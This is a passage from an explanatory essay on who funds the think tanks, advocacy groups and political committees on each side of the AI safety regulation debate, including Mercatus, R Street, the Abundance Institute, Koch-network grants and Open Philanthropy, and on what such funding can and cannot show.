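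Thierer's suspicion of regulators draws on public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed in the 1960s on the assumption that politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. In 1983 Buchanan moved to George Mason University, where Mercatus is based. That year the economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for the two groups that gain from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists sincerely support the ban, and the bootleggers profit from it. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, applied the phrase to AI in 2023. On his account, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists, and company executives who want rules that keep out competitors are the bootleggers.

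Public choice theory applies equally to the opponents of regulation. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. AI developers and their investors are a small group with a lot at stake, while the people whom an AI accident might hurt are a very large group, each with little at stake. The theory therefore predicts well-funded opposition to safety laws at least as readily as it predicts large companies using those laws to their advantage.

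Hayek's argument and public choice theory, like Dickinson's points about institutions, would count against a detailed rule even if the danger behind it were real and nobody were panicking.

### The Abundance Institute and the abundance movement

Despite the shared name, the Abundance Institute is separate from the movement that grew around *Abundance*, a book that the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published in March 2025. The institute had published its technopanic primer ten months earlier. Klein and Thompson argue that liberals have made it too hard to build homes, railways and clean energy, and they want a government that can get more built. The institute also wants faster permits, but it mostly wants governments to leave companies alone.

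Chris Koopman, the institute's founder and chief executive, says it speaks for "businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, the University of Utah piece that quotes him, also lists old fears that now seem ridiculous, such as the belief that cycling caused appendicitis. Like Thierer's examples of past panics, the list leaves out fears that turned out to be justified.

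The wider abundance movement has no common position on AI rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, is one of its favourite politicians. The Abundance Network, which organises for the movement in several cities, built its San Francisco operation with members of Wiener's policy and political team, according to The American Prospect's *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (2026). Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of work on AI risk, also donates to the movement. His foundation, Open Philanthropy, classed a $10,000 grant for the movement's conference as work on risks from advanced AI, as its *Inclusive Abundance Initiative Abundance Conference* records.

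A leaked fundraising document put the movement's funding from three billionaires at $260 million a year, including $40 million from Moskovitz. Zack Rosen, the network's co-founder, told The American Prospect that the $260 million was an estimate of commitments and that actual grants were probably closer to $40 million in total.

Jeff Hauser and Henry Burke of the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence, see the abundance movement as a broad campaign for deregulation. In the group's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), Burke says the movement's supporters are comfortable sharing a stage with groups funded by "big tech figures, oil barons, and committed Trump supporters". But people who agree about housing permits can still disagree about AI. Wiener and the institute, for example, fought over SB 1047.

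### Careers

Thierer worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the 1990s, then directed telecommunications studies at the Cato Institute. He next joined the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank on digital policy that listed Google, Microsoft, AT&T and Comcast among its supporters, and later became its president. When the foundation closed in 2010, he moved to Mercatus.

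Thierer was still at the Progress and Freedom Foundation in July 2009, when he published *Against Techno-Panics* in the magazine of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). ALEC brings companies together with mostly conservative state legislators and circulates model bills for the legislators to introduce. He was presenting the idea to state lawmakers three years before the Mercatus paper gave it an academic form, and more than a decade before those lawmakers took up AI safety.

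Two of the Abundance Institute's leaders previously worked at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. Koopman ran the centre after directing the technology policy programme at Mercatus, according to the centre's *Christopher Koopman*. Neil Chilson was acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. He later worked at the Utah centre and at the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, both part of the industrialist Charles Koch's network, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*.

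These job moves help explain why Mercatus, R Street and the Abundance Institute make such similar arguments, and legislators should not count those arguments as three independent opinions. Such moves are to be expected in any small field, and people who study AI risk also move among a few organisations with the same donors.

### Mercatus and the university foundation

American charities have to publish their tax returns, but most can leave out their donors' names, so researchers have to find each gift in the return of the foundation that made it. Gifts from individuals and companies often leave no public record.

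Koch helped found Mercatus and has long supported it, according to InfluenceWatch's *Charles G Koch Charitable Foundation*. Brian Hooks, who runs Stand Together, was a Mercatus director in 2022 and 2023, according to Civic Intelligence's *Brian Hooks*. But Stand Together Trust, the network's grant-making arm, gave Mercatus only $71,730 in 2024.

Most of the Mercatus Center's money comes through the George Mason University Foundation, which collects gifts for the university. The foundation paid Mercatus $24.6 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, a profile compiled from tax returns. The Charles Koch Foundation gave the university's foundation $23.7 million that year, according to Zeffy's *Charles Koch Foundation*.

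The two sums are close, but they do not prove that Koch's gift paid for nearly all of Mercatus's work, because the university's foundation supports other programmes and these records do not show which gifts funded which payments. Grantable lists the 2024 payment to Mercatus twice, so its total of $259 million for 2021 to 2024 is probably much too high. Another $6.2 million came in 2024 through Vanguard Charitable, which distributes money for donors it does not have to name.

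Google has supported Mercatus too. Tech Transparency Project's *Google and the Koch Network* counted at least 32 groups, including Mercatus and ALEC, that had received money from both Google and the Koch network since 2010. Google publishes the names of the policy groups it supports but not how much it gives them. Mercatus may have been taking Google's money when Thierer defended Gmail's advertising in 2013, but outsiders cannot tell how much it received or whether losing that money would have mattered.

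### R Street's mixed donors

R Street began in 2012 as a breakaway from the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago. Heartland had put up a billboard that linked belief in global warming to Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, the billboard offended donors to Heartland's Washington office, many of them from the insurance industry. The office's staff left and took those donors with them.

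Grantable's *R Street Institute* lists $28.3 million in grants from 58 funders between 2018 and 2025. The largest recorded donor is the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which also supports many liberal and environmental groups:

| Donor | Recorded grants to R Street | Years |
|---|---|---|
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | $7,145,000 | 2020–2024 |
| Knight Foundation | $2,117,460 | 2020–2024 |
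| United States Energy Foundation | $1,900,000 | 2020–2024 |
| Charles Koch Institute | $935,000 | 2020–2022 |

Many of R Street's grants were for clean energy, criminal justice or elections. The Knight Foundation gave it $800,000 in 2024 for technology policy, specifically research on the quality of online information. Hewlett gave it $625,000 that year for general operating costs, so R Street could have spent some of that money on AI.

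The list leaves out $215,908 that Stand Together Trust gave R Street in 2024, perhaps because the trust names its recipients only in an attachment to its tax return. It also leaves out $100,000 from a related Koch organisation, which is reported in Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*. Direct gifts from companies would not appear either, although the list includes several industry associations, such as the Consumer Technology Association with $18,743. R Street received $12.6 million in contributions and grants in 2020 alone, so much of its income must come from donors not on the list.

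Conservatives have accused R Street of working for its donors too. It supports a tax on carbon emissions, and in 2014 the energy lobbyist Thomas Pyle called it a "sword-for-hire" for climate activists, pointing to its money from the Energy Foundation. R Street replied that the identity of its donors was "no more material to the substance of debates" than the identity of Pyle's. In April of that year, however, R Street had itself suggested that two senators supported a subsidy for wind power because they wanted campaign money from the industry.

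### The Abundance Institute's largest known donor

The Abundance Institute depends much more heavily on one source. In its tax return for 2024, Stand Together Trust (2025) reported giving the institute $5,720,600 for general operating costs. The institute's 2024 return showed total revenue of $7,096,663, according to Civic Intelligence. If the two returns cover the same months, the trust provided about 81 percent of that revenue. The names of the other donors are not public.

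The grant was one of the largest that the trust made that year. It also supported many other organisations that have appeared in this history:

| Recipient | Grant from Stand Together Trust, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | $5,720,600 |
| Cato Institute | $1,893,492 |
| American Enterprise Institute | $1,330,000 |
| Reason Foundation, publisher of *Reason* | $1,078,846 |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $395,318 |
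| ALEC | $297,400 |
| TechFreedom | $280,000 |
| R Street Institute | $215,908 |
| Carnegie Endowment | $214,600 |
| Mercatus Center | $71,730 |
| Brookings Institution | $50,000 |

These grants paid for work on many subjects besides AI, and their recipients disagree with one another. Brookings published the article that corrected false claims by SB 1047's opponents, and Carnegie treats state safety laws sympathetically. A grant from the Koch network is therefore a poor guide to what an organisation will say about AI. The Abundance Institute differs mainly because it gets so much of its money from the trust and concentrates on technology.

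The Koch network has a financial interest in AI, but the trust's part of it is small. The trust owned 99.79 percent of a venture fund for AI companies, a share worth about $6.3 million at the end of 2024, or roughly 2 percent of the trust's assets. Koch's company has larger interests. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* reports that Koch, Inc. builds data centres and uses AI throughout its business, and that its oil and gas operations could benefit from data centres' demand for power. These interests give Koch a good reason to want faster permits for power plants and pipelines, but a weaker reason to oppose a law that makes OpenAI publish a safety framework.

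Ideology is a more plausible motive. Koch was funding libertarian organisations in the 1970s, when he helped found Cato. His political group, Americans for Prosperity, told the federal government in March 2025 that more than 800 state AI proposals were "couched in fear of the technology", which is Thierer's argument in brief. Koch's network funds think tanks that make this argument, and its own lobbyists repeat it. The trust forbids grantees to spend its grants on lobbying, but they can still publish papers and testify when legislators invite them.

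### The industry's political committees

AI companies and investors also spend money directly on elections, which charities such as R Street and the Abundance Institute are barred by law from doing. The best-known committee, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is about 14 times the Abundance Institute's 2024 revenue. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees.

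Supporters of AI safety rules responded with a rival network. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, started Public First, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic sells AI models too, so the contest was partly between companies that wanted different rules.

Super PACs must name their donors, so the industry's funding of them is much easier to see than its funding of think tanks. The super PAC Leading the Future wants a single national policy in place of state laws, as Thierer does. Thierer proposed a moratorium more than a year before the group existed, so its spending cannot explain why he holds that view, though it may explain why more politicians came to share it.

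### The charge against the safety movement's donors

The libertarians make a similar accusation about AI safety. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues called part of the movement "Panic-as-a-Business", and the most detailed case for the charge came from a news organisation with no stake in their theory. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described how Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, had paid for much of the AI policy expertise in the capital:

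| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND, a research organisation | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, both in 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in 2022 |
| Fellows who worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Nearly $3 million, set aside in 2022 |

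These sums are far larger than the known Koch grants for work on AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which owed its existence to Open Philanthropy, placed the fellows in the offices of senators who were drafting AI laws. Both organisations said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", and that it also valued ideological diversity. In April 2023 a RAND researcher sent out a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff members. RAND explained his request by saying that the plan was not yet final.

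Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies that such a plan would affect. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench a few large developers. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones.

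Raji and Levine were each right about a different kind of law. A licence can keep newcomers out, as the history of American television shows. The disclosure laws that states later passed put their main duties on the largest companies, as Levine had described. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which also counts against the theory that Open Philanthropy wanted licensing to enrich Anthropic.

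The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has rich donors as well. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. Musk had an obvious conflict of interest when he signed the pause letter, because he had set up an AI company that month and a pause would have given it time to catch up. But he had been warning about AI since 2014, so he did not invent the fear to help that company.

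These donors did not originate concern about AI. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener, another founder of computer science, warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine in time. Monmouth's 2015 poll found that many Americans were already worried when Open Philanthropy had barely begun to fund the subject. Hinton worked at Google, rather than at a safety charity, for the decade before his warnings.

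The donors did change how much attention the concern received and which version of it reached Congress. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained to Politico that Congress has time for only one attempt at AI policy and that donors were pushing it towards "speculative science fiction". Few people were paying for as many fellows to work on discrimination or privacy. His complaint would be reasonable even if the risk of extinction were high, because legislators should know who chose and paid for their advisers.

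### What funding can show

Donors can change a debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 analysts support a proposed law and 50 oppose it, and each writes one paper a year in their spare time. A donor then hires 20 of the opponents to work full time, and each of them writes ten papers a year. Opponents now write 230 papers a year and supporters write 50, so opponents write 82 percent of the papers although opinion is still evenly divided. Every analyst is sincere, but a legislator who judged expert opinion by counting papers would wrongly conclude that most experts oppose the law.

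Funding on both sides of the AI debate probably works mainly by selecting people who already agree with the funder. Koch's network did not have to persuade Koopman or Chilson to distrust regulation, and Open Philanthropy did not have to persuade the people it hired to worry about AI. Young researchers can also see which conclusions lead to jobs, and an analyst who changes their mind may have to find another employer.

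To show that a donor had bought an opinion, a critic would need evidence such as a position that changed after a gift or a finding that an employer suppressed. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn, who led its research on monopolies, soon after he praised a European fine against Google, one of its donors. New America denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct. The timing and some internal emails are public, but people still disagree about what happened. Nobody has produced comparable evidence about Thierer or the leading safety researchers.

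Some positions clearly went against a donor's interest. R Street took Koch money while supporting a carbon tax. The Progress and Freedom Foundation, which Google, AT&T and Comcast all supported, opposed the net neutrality rules that Google was campaigning for, though this suited AT&T and Comcast. Dean Ball came from Mercatus and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, which DeSmog lists as a group supported by Stand Together Trust. He nevertheless wants a federal transparency law for frontier developers. On the other side, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the forecasting tournament in which superforecasters judged extinction from AI very unlikely. Moskovitz also funds the abundance movement's campaigns to remove rules on building, which is hard to explain if he simply fears new technology.

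A donor's motive does not make a claim false. The research on Google and the Koch network came from a project that had taken money from Oracle, one of Google's rivals. Oracle had a motive to embarrass Google, but readers can check the project's claims against the list of groups that Google publishes.

Funding matters most when readers cannot check a claim. Anyone can read SB 1047 and see whether it would have sent developers to prison for a wrong prediction, so it hardly matters who funded the people who said it would. An estimate of what a law will cost, or of how likely a model is to cause a disaster, depends on assumptions that a legislator has no time to examine. A witness who offers such an estimate should say who paid for it, regardless of whether the money came from Koch, Moskovitz or an AI company.
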